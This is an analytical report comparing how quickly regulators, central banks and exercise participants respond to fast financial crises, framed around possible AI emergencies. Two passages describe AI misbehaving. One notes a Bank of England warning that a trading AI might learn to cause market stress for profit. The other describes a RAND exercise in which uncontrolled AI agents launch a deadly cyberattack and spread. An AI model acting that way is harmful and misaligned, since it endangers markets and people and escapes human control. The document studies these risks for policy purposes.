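SEC chairman Mary Schapiro called the heads of the exchanges to a meeting early the next week. On May 18, the SEC (2010) announced that the exchanges had agreed on a circuit breaker for individual shares. If a share's price moved 10% or more within five minutes, every American exchange would stop trading it for five minutes.

The SEC approved the rule 35 days after the crash. The exchanges took 12 of those days to agree on the rule and start filing their proposals. Publishing the proposals took another 6, the public had 10 days to comment, and the SEC spent the last 7 reviewing the comments. The comment period ended on June 3, according to an SEC statement (2010), although the approval order published in the Federal Register (2010) counts 26 letters received as of June 7. Approval came 17 days after publication, which was unusually quick, and the SEC had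 to find "good cause" to approve the rule in less than 30.

| Date | Step | Days after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| May 18, 2010 | Exchanges start filing proposals, and staff publish preliminary findings | 12 |
| June 10, 2010 | SEC approves the circuit breaker for individual shares | 35 |
| September 30, 2010 | Date of the final joint report | 147 |
| February 18, 2011 | Advisory committee recommends reforms | 288 |
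| May 31, 2012 | SEC approves the "limit up-limit down" system | 756 |
| April 8, 2013 | Limit up-limit down starts | 1,068 |
| April 21, 2015 | Authorities announce charges against a trader, Navinder Sarao | 1,811 |

The dates of the three reports come from the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010) announced the final report's public release on October 1, a day later than the CFTC's date for it.

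Regulators approved the circuit breaker on June 10, almost four months before they finished explaining the crash. Exchanges could start using it the next day (SEC, 2010). Two weeks after the crash, Schapiro (2010) had told senators that the SEC was working on limits to price moves while still investigating the causes. Acting before the investigation ended was sensible because a brief halt can help whatever the cause, and the rule was a pilot that the SEC could revise.

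Letters in the Federal Register show that the SEC sacrificed coverage for speed. The rule at first covered only shares in the S&P 500. It left out exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like shares, although many of these funds had been hit hard in the crash. The investment company BlackRock calculated that a 10% threshold would have halted trading in only 58 of the 500 shares on May 6, compared with 309 at a 5% threshold. The SEC counted about 30 shares that fell by 10% within five minutes. BlackRock's figure may be higher because the rule also applied to sudden rises, including those in the rebound.

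Larry Harris, a finance professor, doubted that halts always calm a market. They help only if buyers or better information arrive before trading resumes. On May 6 many traders would have assumed that bad news had caused the fall, so a halt might have given more of them time to place sell orders. In another letter, the trading firm Knight Capital wanted a threshold of at least 15% and preferred "unencumbered market forces" to artificial restrictions wherever possible.

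A single mistaken trade could set off the new rule. In the rule's first week, an erroneous trade at about twice the normal price halted trading in Washington Post Company shares. Limit up-limit down deals with this problem by blocking trades outside a moving band around the share's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

The SEC approved the improved system as a pilot more than two years after the crash, in *Joint Industry Plans; Order Approving, on a Pilot Basis* (2012). Davis Polk's *SEC Approves “Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Tighter Circuit Breakers* gives February 4, 2013 as the planned start, but *Regulatory Notice 13-12* (2013), from the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, has the first phase starting on April 8. The pilot was supposed to last a year, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan;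 Notice of Filing of the Seventh Amendment* (2014), but it lasted six and a half. MIAX's *PRIME Pilot Reports* dates the permanent version to October 2019.

### The dispute over causes

Early explanations included a mistyped order, a jump in the yen, a hedge fund's large options purchase and traders flooding the exchanges with messages to slow down their rivals. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) pointed to a severe imbalance between sellers and buyers. The final report identified the 75,000-contract sale as the start of the chain of events.

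That sale can't be the whole explanation. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the price hit its low, so more than half of its sales came while the price was recovering. Andrei Kirilenko, an economist at the CFTC, and several co-authors sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by how they behaved that day. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash, but that their response to the selling made prices more volatile.

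Almost five years later, prosecutors named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. He used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. The orders made it look as if many people wanted to sell, which pushed the price down, and he profited from the drop. According to the CFTC (2015), the Department of Justice filed its criminal complaint on February 11, 2015, but kept it sealed until British police arrested him on April 21.

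Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and agreed to pay more than $38 million in a parallel civil case. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted that on the day of the crash his program changed its orders more than 81,000 times and sold only 81 contracts. At their peak, the fake orders made up 20–29% of all visible offers to sell E-minis. He also admitted that they had contributed to the extreme imbalance in the market.

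It is much less certain that Sarao's orders caused the crash. The program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall began. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* argues that Sarao's conduct that day was habitual and therefore did not cause the crash. The CFTC's own complaint lends this some support, because it alleges that he used the program on more than 400 days, only one of which had a Flash Crash. But orders that do little harm on most days can still matter when buyers are already leaving. Most plausibly, Sarao made the market somewhat more fragile, while the large sale and the withdrawal of buyers caused most of the fall.

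### Other fast market failures

The table compares the Flash Crash with four later events, using regulators' reports and the general historical record. The last column shows the time from the event to the official explanation, divided by the length of the event. For the Flash Crash this is 147 days × 1,440 minutes per day ÷ 28 minutes, or about 7,600.

| Event | Length | Time to official explanation | Ratio |
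|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, May 6, 2010 | 28 minutes | 147 days | 7,600 |
| Knight Capital, August 1, 2012 | 45 minutes | 441 days | 14,000 |
| US Treasury bonds, October 15, 2014 | 12 minutes | 271 days | 33,000 |
| American shares and funds, August 24, 2015 | About an hour | 127 days | 3,000 |
| European shares, May 2, 2022 | About 5 minutes | 751 days | 220,000 |

These ratios show how far apart the two timescales are, but they are a bad way to rank regulators. A shorter event produces a higher ratio even if the investigators work equally fast. The ratio also depends on which document counts as the explanation. For the Flash Crash, using the preliminary report lowers it to about 600. In the case with the longest delay in the table, the public learned the basic cause the same day, when Citigroup admitted that one of its traders had made a mistake.

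Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, two years after its letter to the SEC. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and the old code there sent millions of unwanted orders. The SEC later found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. The circuit breakers were of limited use because they responded to changes in share prices, not to a single firm's losses.

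The Treasury case is the least resolved. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell and rebounded sharply within 12 minutes, with no obvious news to explain it. In their joint report, five American authorities did not trace the move to one cause.

On August 24, 2015, share prices fell steeply at the opening after overnight losses in Asian markets. Limit up-limit down, the rule written in response to the 2010 crash, halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds that day. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they owned. The halts may have prolonged this, since dealers couldn't easily price a fund while trading in many of its shares had stopped. The exchanges later changed how shares reopen after a halt.

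In the European case, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked most of it, but a program sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest. A pop-up window had listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines. The Swedish market briefly fell by about 8%.

The most recent cases are harder to time. *跌停潮之后* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that the South Korean share index fell 9.99% on June 23, 2026, triggering a 20-minute halt. The decline was much slower than the Flash Crash, and the halt did not lead to a lasting recovery. By July 21 the index was 26% below its high for the year. A pause could not remove investors' reasons for selling, which included doubts about spending on AI. The article argues that algorithmic trading compressed several weeks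 of falling technology share prices into a few days, but did not start the slump.

A dispute over India's closing auction, which sets the day's final price, was still going on in October. *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil* (Lai, 2026) reports that the head of the National Stock Exchange wanted traders to retrain their algorithms instead of asking the regulator to change the auction. An official account of either event that gives a date to measure from is hard to find.

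### Regulators and AI trading

Regulators have started to look at trading programs that learn their own strategies. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that such a program might learn that it makes more money when markets are under stress, and then act to cause that stress. Sarao had a similar incentive, but investigators could look for a person with a motive. If several learning programs pushed prices down together without anyone intending it, investigators might take longer to explain the fall than they did in his case.

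Much of the recent debate is about who should have controls in place beforehand. The Chinese article proposes several levels of circuit breaker and fees for cancelling large numbers of orders. Dempster (2026), in *AI's Next Flash Crash?*, urges brokers to update their controls before a market event forces them to, though Dempster is a brokerage executive and so not a neutral observer. The trading firm Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026. By September 21, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England were examining how banks control the risks of intraday lending to such firms, according to Oral (2026) in *Wall Street’te 15 milyar dolarlık kayıp alarmı*.

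### What the logs leave out

Market logs time events more precisely than any other evidence covered so far, and they do not rely on witnesses' memories. They are much less useful for explaining why a trader stopped buying. A log of completed trades also omits cancelled orders, which were central to Sarao's scheme.

In 2010 there was no single log, so staff had to combine records from many exchanges and firms, which probably accounts for some of the 147 days. The SEC proposed a combined record of every order on May 26, 20 days after the crash, but brokers did not start reporting to it until June 2020.

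The logs also don't record what happened inside the agencies. The public record gives the dates on which the exchanges met, filed and won approval, but there is no equivalent of Kennedy's tapes to show when Schapiro decided that a new rule was necessary, who objected or how long the argument lasted. Noticing time was probably minutes, because traders could see the fall on their screens, but decision time can only be measured from the public dates.

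### Too slow, or a sensible division of work

The case that regulators failed to keep up is strongest on misconduct. According to the CFTC's complaint, Sarao was still spoofing in April 2015, almost five years after the crash. The combined record of orders took a decade to begin, and the improved circuit breakers added to the disorder on a turbulent morning in 2015.

The opposite reading is that committees should not be expected to act within five milliseconds. An exchange's engineers had written a rule in advance that worked in seconds, and officials then spent weeks or years improving the rules. In 2012 the SEC tightened the market-wide circuit breaker, lowering its first threshold to a 7% fall. That rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, without any official having to make a decision on the day.

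The second reading fits the price crashes better. The 35-day response was quick for rule-making, and three years is tolerable when a temporary rule is already in force. But the division of work succeeded partly because the Flash Crash was easy to undo. The companies were worth about as much at 3:00 p.m. as at 2:30, and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades, whereas Knight could not recover its losses that way.

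A conflict between AI systems might do damage that nobody can undo. Operating a circuit breaker is also simpler than using an opportunity as a government, because a circuit breaker only has to stop something when a number crosses a threshold. Its designers knew to watch prices. It would be much harder to choose a number that shows two AI systems have begun to fight, or to write a rule in advance for what people should do with the opportunity.

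## Central banks and finance ministries in financial panics

Central banks can create the cash that frightened banks and investors need, which an automatic halt in trading doesn't supply, and finance ministries can promise to cover losses. In the best-known panics they usually acted within a week, and sometimes within hours. Measures that needed a new law often took longer.

Speed matters because a panic makes itself worse. If some customers withdraw their money from a bank, the others have a reason to hurry, since the bank has lent out most of its deposits and can't repay everyone at once. The bank then has to sell assets at low prices, which weakens other banks that own the same assets. A central bank can break this cycle by lending against good collateral or by buying the assets itself.

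### Two statements by the Federal Reserve

American share prices fell by more than a fifth on Monday, October 19, 1987. At 8:41 the next morning, before the stock market opened, the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, issued a one-sentence statement affirming its "readiness to serve as a source of liquidity", or ready cash. The Fed also lent out government bonds that were in short supply and let a key short-term interest rate fall from 7.5% to 7% (Nygaard 2019, *The Federal Reserve’s Response to the 1987 Market Crash*). It privately encouraged banks to keep lending on their usual terms (Federal Reserve History, *Stock Market Crash of 1987*).

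The promise did not end the danger at once. Parry (1997) recalled in *The October '87 Crash Ten Years Later* that on the Tuesday the market threatened to disintegrate and endanger the whole financial system. Prices swung wildly that day before closing higher.

On September 11, 2001, the Fed told banks at 9:44 a.m. that its payment system was working, 41 minutes after the second plane hit the World Trade Center. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, was at a conference in Switzerland, according to CNNfn's *Fed ready with money* (2001). The vice chairman, Roger Ferguson, consulted the heads of the regional Reserve Banks and decided to issue a public statement without waiting for more information, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Federal Reserve's Response to the September 11 Terrorist Attacks*. Fox Business' *Remembering 9/11* puts the statement's release at about noon. In its two sentences,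 the Fed said that it was "open and operating" and that banks could borrow through the discount window, its standing lending facility. By the next day banks had borrowed about $45 billion.

### Ten responses compared

The table draws on the sources in this section and on dates from the general historical record. The noticing times are the least certain because officials rarely record when they recognise a crisis.

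| Start of the clock | Noticing time | Decision time | Implementation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares crash, October 19, 1987, 9:30 a.m. | Up to 6½ hours | About 17 hours (promise of cash) | Same day |
| Second plane hits, September 11, 2001, 9:03 a.m. | Minutes | About 3 hours (public statement) | Same day |
| Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy, September 15, 2008 | 3 days | 15 days (rescue law) | 25 days (first money reaches banks) |
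| A large money market fund reports losses, September 16, 2008 | Hours | 2½ days (guarantee) | 10 days |
| US government bond market seizes up, about March 9, 2020 | 3 days | 3 days (large purchases) | 1 day |
| Italian bonds fall, March 12, 2020 | Hours | 6 days (€750 billion programme) | 8 days |
| UK government bonds fall, September 23, 2022 | 4½ days | About 15 hours (purchases) | Hours |
| Run on Silicon Valley Bank, March 9, 2023 | Same day | 3 days (guarantee) | Overnight |
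| Yen passes 163 to the dollar, about July 22, 2026 | Same day | 8 days (yen purchases) | Same day |
| South Korean shares fall 5%, November 20, 2026 | Hours | 2 days (emergency measures) | 2 days |

Some of these responses followed earlier official actions. The Fed offered large short-term loans on March 12, 2020, three days before it announced its main purchases of government bonds. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023, a day after the run began and two days before the government guaranteed all its deposits. Measuring to the earlier actions would cut both response times by half or more.

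These are also mostly cases in which somebody intervened, and a table of famous rescues makes the authorities look more reliable than they are. Officials spent the weekend before Lehman's bankruptcy looking for a buyer for the investment bank, but failed to find one.

### Five days in September 2022

The British case has the best public record of what a central bank knew each day. Sir Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, set it out in a letter to Parliament a week after the rescue.

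On the morning of Friday, September 23, Kwasi Kwarteng, Britain's finance minister, announced large tax cuts without explaining how the government would pay for them. Investors sold sterling and gilts (British government bonds). The selling lowered gilt prices and so raised yields, the return a buyer earns.

The fall hurt pension funds that had used liability-driven investment (LDI), a strategy that involves borrowing to own more gilts. Suppose an LDI fund owns £100 of gilts and has borrowed £50 to buy them. If the gilts lose 30% of their value, the fund owns £70 of gilts and still owes £50, so its net assets have fallen from £50 to £20. To bring its debt back to half its holdings, it must sell £30 of gilts or get new money from the pension funds that invest in it. If many LDI funds sell together, the price falls further and they all have to sell again.

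On the Friday, LDI managers told the Bank that they would be in difficulty if conditions persisted (Cunliffe, 2022). By Monday evening, their reports implied forced sales of at least £50 billion in a market that had recently traded about £12 billion a day. Yields fell on Tuesday morning, and the Bank heard that the funds might be able to sell in a more orderly way. But by evening 30-year yields had risen 0.67 percentage points since the morning, and several managers warned that their funds would probably have to start winding up the next day.

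Bank staff designed the rescue overnight, in close contact with the Treasury. Few people had to agree to it:

- The Bank's executives took the decision.
- Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, recommended action on Wednesday morning.
- The Treasury agreed to cover any losses.

The Bank of England briefed the committee that sets interest rates but did not need a vote in Parliament. Late that morning the Bank announced that it would buy long-dated gilts, initially up to £5 billion a day, until October 14. Thirty-year yields fell by more than a percentage point the same day.

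The Bank announced its response about five days after the chancellor's announcement, and it spent more of that time recognising the crisis than deciding what to do. If it recognised the crisis on Tuesday evening, recognition took four and a half days and the decision about half a day. Monday evening is also defensible, in which case recognition took three and a half days and the decision a day and a half.

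Most of the first day's recovery came from the Bank's promise to buy gilts. In its first six auctions it bought only £3.7 billion, about an eighth of what its limit allowed. But yields rose again in October, and the Bank expanded its operations on October 10 and 11 (Cunliffe 2022, second letter). By the time it stopped on October 14, it had bought about £19 billion of gilts and given the pension funds two and a half weeks to raise money. Kwarteng lost his job that day. His successor reversed most of the tax cuts on October 17, 24 days after their announcement started the panic.

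### Why central banks can act so quickly

Central banks are usually the fastest governing bodies in this record, although individual air traffic controllers and military commanders have acted faster. One reason is that the law lets a few people decide. Even the guarantee for Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, which needed more consent than most, required only two-thirds majorities on two small boards and the approval of the Treasury secretary, who had to consult the president.

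The best evidence that existing legal authority speeds up a response comes from September 2008, when the same officials used several kinds of authority in the same panic. The day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Fed lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG under an emergency power it already had. Three days after that loan, the Treasury used an existing fund to guarantee money market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts. Congress did not pass the rescue law, which those officials wanted just as urgently, until October 3.

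Central banks also have most of their tools ready. The Bank of England had never before intervened in the gilt market under its legal duty to protect financial stability, but it had been buying gilts for other purposes since 2009, so it already had the auctions, accounts and trained staff. The Fed even had a model for its 2001 statement in the pledge it made after the 1987 crash. Crutsinger noted the similarity in an Associated Press report that day.

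Unlike most emergency orders, a central bank's announcement can work before anyone carries it out. If depositors believe that the authorities will repay them, they no longer need to rush to withdraw their money. On March 23, 2020, the Fed said it would support the corporate bond market. Borrowing conditions for large companies soon began to improve, although the Fed bought nothing under that programme until May 12. People believe such promises because a central bank can create unlimited amounts of its own currency.

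A careless announcement can do harm just as quickly. Italian bonds fell sharply after Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said that it was not the bank's job to narrow the gap between member countries' borrowing costs. Six days later the bank announced a €750 billion programme, which Fortune (2020) describes as an effort to stop a panic the bank had helped to start.

Finally, authorities can prepare a response while markets are closed. The Fed prepared its 1987 statement overnight, and the Bank of England worked on its 2022 intervention during the night of September 27. The Fed announced its large bond purchases on Sunday, March 15, 2020, and the American authorities guaranteed Silicon Valley Bank's deposits on a Sunday too. In 2001 the stock market stayed shut until September 17. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Releases* show that by then the Fed had arranged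 to supply dollars to central banks in Europe, Canada and Britain. It cut interest rates on the morning trading resumed.

The damage stops while markets are closed, so officials who take two days to decide over a weekend may lose no trading time. AI systems in conflict with one another would not stop for the weekend, and a promise of cash would be unlikely to end the conflict. Central bankers' response times are therefore a poor guide to how quickly officials would contain that kind of crisis, though those officials could copy the central bankers' use of standing powers and rehearsed tools.

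### When a legislature has to agree

Congress took 15 days to pass the 2008 rescue law after Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Fed chairman Ben Bernanke asked its leaders for help on September 18. The House of Representatives rejected the bill 228 to 205 on September 29, and share prices fell almost 9% that day. The House passed a revised version on October 3, and President Bush signed it within hours.

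The delay was only partly due to a lack of preparation. In April 2008, Treasury staff had written a plan for rescuing banks, but the department had no legal power to carry it out. After the law passed, the Treasury, which had asked for money to buy troubled assets, decided to invest directly in banks. It paid out the first capital on October 28.

Legislatures can pass emergency laws within days. President Roosevelt closed every American bank on March 6, 1933, and Congress passed an emergency banking law on March 9, the day it received the bill. In 2020 President Trump signed a $2 trillion relief law eight days after the first Senate draft. Relying on a legislature mainly adds uncertainty. In September 2008 nobody could promise depositors or investors that Congress would approve a rescue.

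Congress used some of that delay for useful scrutiny, adding oversight bodies to the 2008 law and releasing the money in stages. A central bank that commits billions overnight faces such checks only afterwards, so Cunliffe explained the gilt purchases to Parliament a week after they began.

### The interventions of 2026

The most recent case in the table began on Friday, November 20, 2026, when South Korean shares fell by more than 5% and the American Nasdaq index fell by a similar amount. According to iNews24, the finance minister met the central bank governor and the two chief financial regulators on Sunday. Before trading resumed, they began preparing a fund that can buy shares to steady the market. They also relaxed limits on companies buying back their own shares, effective Tuesday. The Korea Daily's *Securities Stabilization Fund* (2026) links the measures to fears of another "Black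 Monday".

Two days is a quick response if measured from that Friday, but the market had already fallen by more than 45% since June, according to Securities Times. An emergency meeting on November 6 had suspended for three months a collateral rule that might have forced investors to sell. The November 22 measures were the latest in a series, and the fund was only on standby.

Japan waited longer to support its currency, probably by choice. The finance minister warned on July 22 that the government would act if necessary, according to News On Japan's *Finance Minister Hints at Yen Intervention*. Eight days later Japan bought a record 7.98 trillion yen in one day, and on July 31 the United States joined in. The delay does not necessarily mean that officials were undecided, because a surprise purchase hurts speculators more than an expected one. The yen strengthened from above 163 per dollar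 to about 155 by August 3, but it was back at around 158 in November, according to Xinhua's *Japan's record single-day yen intervention revealed in official Q3 data* (2026). A country defending its currency has to spend foreign reserves, which can run out, whereas a central bank can create its own money.

American efforts to lower long-term borrowing costs also show when an announcement stops working. Yields had been rising since late February, but fell at once when the Treasury said on August 19 that it would at least double its purchases of older long-term bonds. *Treasury buyback fails to shock and awe the bond market* (Phillips, 2026) reports that rates rose despite a further increase in purchases in September. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What the Treasury’s Buyback Surprise Says About the Bond Market* calls such purchases "more signal than substance". A signal can calm investors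 who are selling only because others are, but these investors were worried about inflation and government debt.

### What the databases count

A cross-country distribution of response times for financial panics is hard to find. A researcher could build one from the detailed case studies that the Yale Program on Financial Stability publishes, including Nygaard's study of 1987.

The best new source, *Central banks as buyers of last resort* (Chavaz, Schrimpf and Smets, 2026), compiles a database of almost 100 purchase programmes that 22 central banks launched over the past 25 years. About two-thirds were clearly meant to repair a malfunctioning market rather than to stimulate the economy. Central banks often bought quickly and in fairly small amounts, but tended to be slow to sell. The Bank of England was an exception, having sold its emergency gilts by mid-January 2023. The database records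 the size, duration and unwinding of purchases. A study of response times would also need the date when each market first came under strain.

Chavaz and colleagues also explain that officials can be slow to recognise a broken market because it is hard to distinguish from one that is correctly reacting to bad news. In Britain in 2022 the market was both broken and reacting to bad news, since investors had good reason to demand higher yields after the chancellor's announcement.

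The International Monetary Fund's database of banking crises, by Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia, lists 151 crises between 1970 and 2017, but counts a crisis as systemic only once the authorities have intervened significantly. Response times measured from that date would be close to zero by definition, and banking troubles that governments ignored might not appear in the database at all.

Counts of interventions can also be misleading. Fritz (2026) reports 552 government and central bank purchases of debt since 2009, of which 368 were in 2020. But 310 of those came from only two programmes, because the database has a separate entry for each company whose debt the central bank bought.

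### Quick rescues after long neglect

These short response times are arguably measured from too late a starting point. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee highlighted borrowing by LDI funds in November 2018, nearly four years before the rescue. It assessed whether large pension schemes could meet demands for cash after a sudden rise in interest rates of up to one percentage point. In 2022 the yield on 30-year gilts rose by 1.6 percentage points in a few days.

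The Fed supervised Silicon Valley Bank directly, and its own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Trouble in American mortgage lending had been disrupting markets for more than a year before Lehman's bankruptcy.

The authorities have a partial defence. Cunliffe points out that the largest one-day rise in long-term gilt yields since 2000 had been 0.29 percentage points, and that the Bank did not regulate pension schemes or LDI funds. Financial systems have many visible weaknesses, and most do not cause a panic in any given year, so it would be unfair to measure response times from the first warning about each one. But the regulators could have required bigger cushions without predicting the date of the crisis. In March 2023 the same committee recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise of about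 2.5 percentage points, and it could have recommended something similar in 2018.

Given this objection, the rescue times still show how fast an institution can act once prices force it to, but they are weak evidence of how soon it will repair a known fault. Quick rescues may even prolong the neglect of such faults, because investors who expect help have less reason to be careful.

The American government bond market gives some reason for that worry. The Fed rescued it in March 2020, partly because hedge funds were selling bonds they had bought with borrowed money. *High public debt and shifting financial markets* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, finds that hedge funds play a growing role in government bond markets, often borrowing heavily. Beth Hammack, who heads the Cleveland Fed, was still arguing in November 2026 that officials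 should agree on criteria for intervention while markets were calm, according to EconoTimes' *Hammack Urges Two Tests Before Fed Treasury Intervention* (2026). Clear criteria might have shortened the four and a half days the Bank of England took to recognise its crisis, though they would not have given the pension funds larger financial buffers.

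## Simulations and exercises: what time pressure does to decisions

Robert Kennedy guessed that a 24-hour deadline would have led his brother's advisers to a more dangerous choice. Experimenters can test guesses like this by giving similar groups different deadlines. Their results show fairly clearly that people make more mistakes when they have to hurry, but not whether hurried groups consider fewer options or take more risks. Since 2025, officials have also taken part in exercises on AI emergencies, which give some idea of what they would want to do but not of how quickly they would agree on it.

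### Hermann's simulated crises

In the 1960s Charles Hermann tested his theory of crises with the Inter-Nation Simulation, a game in which players lead imaginary countries and a computer calculates what happens inside each one. Real crises often combine threat, lack of time and surprise, but in a simulation Hermann could examine the effect of each separately.

Shapiro and Gilbert (1975) summarise his results in *Crisis Management*, a review of more than 100 studies for the US Defense Department's research agency. Groups considered more options when they had less time, when they were under greater threat, and when they faced a serious threat with little time. They also came up with more options when they had expected the situation than when it took them by surprise. The review gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

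The result for time is surprising, because Hermann had suggested that a government with more time could search more widely for a response. The players seem to have spent the extra time on other parts of the decision. In October 1962, Kennedy's advisers similarly spent much of the week testing options they already had.

Hermann also found that players in a crisis glossed over important differences between their options. Counting options can therefore miss the main harm of a deadline, because a long list is of little use to a group that has no time to find the flaws in each item.

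Margaret Hermann studied the players' emotions in 11 runs of the simulation with 163 Navy petty officers. A greater threat and a shorter deadline made them more anxious, frustrated and hostile. But players who felt this way also did more to deal with the problem, such as writing messages and holding conferences, so some pressure may help prompt a slow group to act.

Shapiro and Gilbert nevertheless listed it as well established that time pressure reduces the number of options people consider. They relied mainly on general reviews and on studies of real crises, such as Glenn Paige's comparison of the American decisions on Korea and Cuba. Those two crises differed in many ways besides the time available. Hermann's experiment is better evidence about cause, but it is only one experiment, and its players were not running a real government.

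### More mistakes, especially when people have to relay information

The evidence on mistakes is more consistent. In one experiment in the review, people had to make five times as many decisions in the same time and made fifteen times as many errors, so each decision was about three times as likely to be wrong. In another, people under time pressure made more errors when choosing between words.

Time pressure can increase the amount of work a group gets done. In a 1960 experiment, researchers told groups different things about how much time they had left to finish a task. Output was highest under moderate pressure and fell when the pressure became intense. The researchers counted the operations each group completed but did not measure the quality of its choices, so a group that made poor choices quickly could still have scored well.

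Government decisions also depend on people passing information to one another. The psychologists John Lanzetta and Thornton Roby had three-man groups adjust the controls of a simulated aircraft. In some groups, each man could read most of the instruments he needed, while in others he could read none and relied on his colleagues for the readings. The groups that relied on colleagues did worse, and performance fell sharply when a lot of information had to come from several people. All the groups made more errors when the readings changed faster, even if the changes were predictable.

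Lanzetta and Roby concluded that the groups could handle the information but lacked an efficient way to spot changes and tell the right person. Air traffic controllers had a similar problem getting news of the hijackings to the military on September 11, 2001.

Practice reduces some of these problems. When Lanzetta and Roby had groups defend three targets against simulated bombers, the groups with more aircraft to track did worse at first but improved with repetition. Another experiment compared established groups with groups formed for the experiment. When members strongly disagreed, the established groups made more accurate decisions than usual, while the new groups did slightly worse. This is a reason to set up crisis teams in advance, although none of the groups studied were governments.

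### Whether hurried people take more risks

One experiment in the review found that people under stress chose riskier options on average. But stress is not the same as a deadline, and it had this effect even when it was unrelated to the decision.

Siegfried Streufert and his colleagues found that groups took more risks the longer they spent on a crisis. In one of their experiments, 44 two-man teams fought a simulated war over six half-hour periods. Risky military moves, defined as aggressive ones that exposed troops or equipment to immediate attack, became more common as the game went on, whether the news was getting better or worse. In a related experiment, players rated the same objective level of risk lower in the last of five trials than in the first. People may get used to danger, in which case a long crisis could produce more reckless decisions than a short one.

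In a later and more direct test of time pressure, the economists Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann reported in 2013 that it had no effect on people's willingness to gamble when they could only gain money, but made them more cautious when they could only lose it. The participants were individuals betting small sums, which is very different from a cabinet deciding whether to order a bombing.

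Fast decisions and risky decisions might still go together in real crises, because the same people tend to make both. In a simulated business decision with 79 players, those more willing to take risks decided faster and asked for less information. A historian comparing quick decisions with slow ones could easily mistake a difference between leaders for an effect of the deadline.

The stronger concern about time pressure is therefore that a hurried group will misunderstand the situation and take a large risk without realising it. The claim that time pressure makes leaders reckless is weaker than it first appears.

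### When machines set the pace

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame for its 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The players directed countries whose forces included many autonomous weapons, and they signalled resolve by choosing how much freedom to give those weapons. The speed of the machines led to escalation that the players had not intended.

The warning is plausible, but a single game is weak evidence that speed was the cause. To isolate its effect, the organisers would have to give several groups the same crisis with slower machines. The result also concerns a different kind of delay from Hermann's simulation, where players had to choose quickly. RAND's players had partly made their choice in advance, when they decided how freely the weapons could act.

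### Exercises on AI emergencies

Some recent exercises have placed officials in a simulated AI emergency. In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start work immediately on the most challenging scenarios, though it calls its findings preliminary.

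RAND has published more detail about an exercise on loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs, each with different players. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior.

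In the first half, the players learned of a huge cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out and were spreading around the world.

The organisers told the players what was happening, so the published report can't show how long they would have needed to work it out themselves. According to the report, the players very much wanted to know whether China or an AI system was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If it was an AI system, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They thought the United States could not do both.

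The groups did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In a real crisis, a government might save days by taking these steps before establishing blame.

All four groups wanted to shut down the most dangerous or vulnerable machines, but they did not know which ones those were or whether the government could do it. They would also have needed help from the companies that built and ran the machines, some of them abroad. In the second half, every group wanted to attack the AI agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what civilians should do but could not agree.

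Players in the exercise said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. Fear of another attack may therefore affect risk-taking more than an official deadline does. The evidence is limited, because it comes from what players said about themselves rather than from comparing groups that did and did not fear another attack.

The exercise is even weaker evidence on whether time pressure narrows the options people consider, because simulated staff gave the players some courses of action. The players could add their own, but we can't know what they would have thought of without that help.

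*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger set of ten exercises, in which 119 participants faced a different emergency: a pandemic after the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The published accounts of these AI exercises are most useful for showing which powers and plans officials think they lack. Data on how long groups took to reach agreement are hard to find.

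### How far a game resembles a crisis

People who know they are playing a game can order an attack without fearing that anyone will die. They may also decide sooner because the session is about to end. A two-hour exercise with two stages leaves about an hour for each, including the briefing, so a group that decides within an hour may only be keeping to the timetable.

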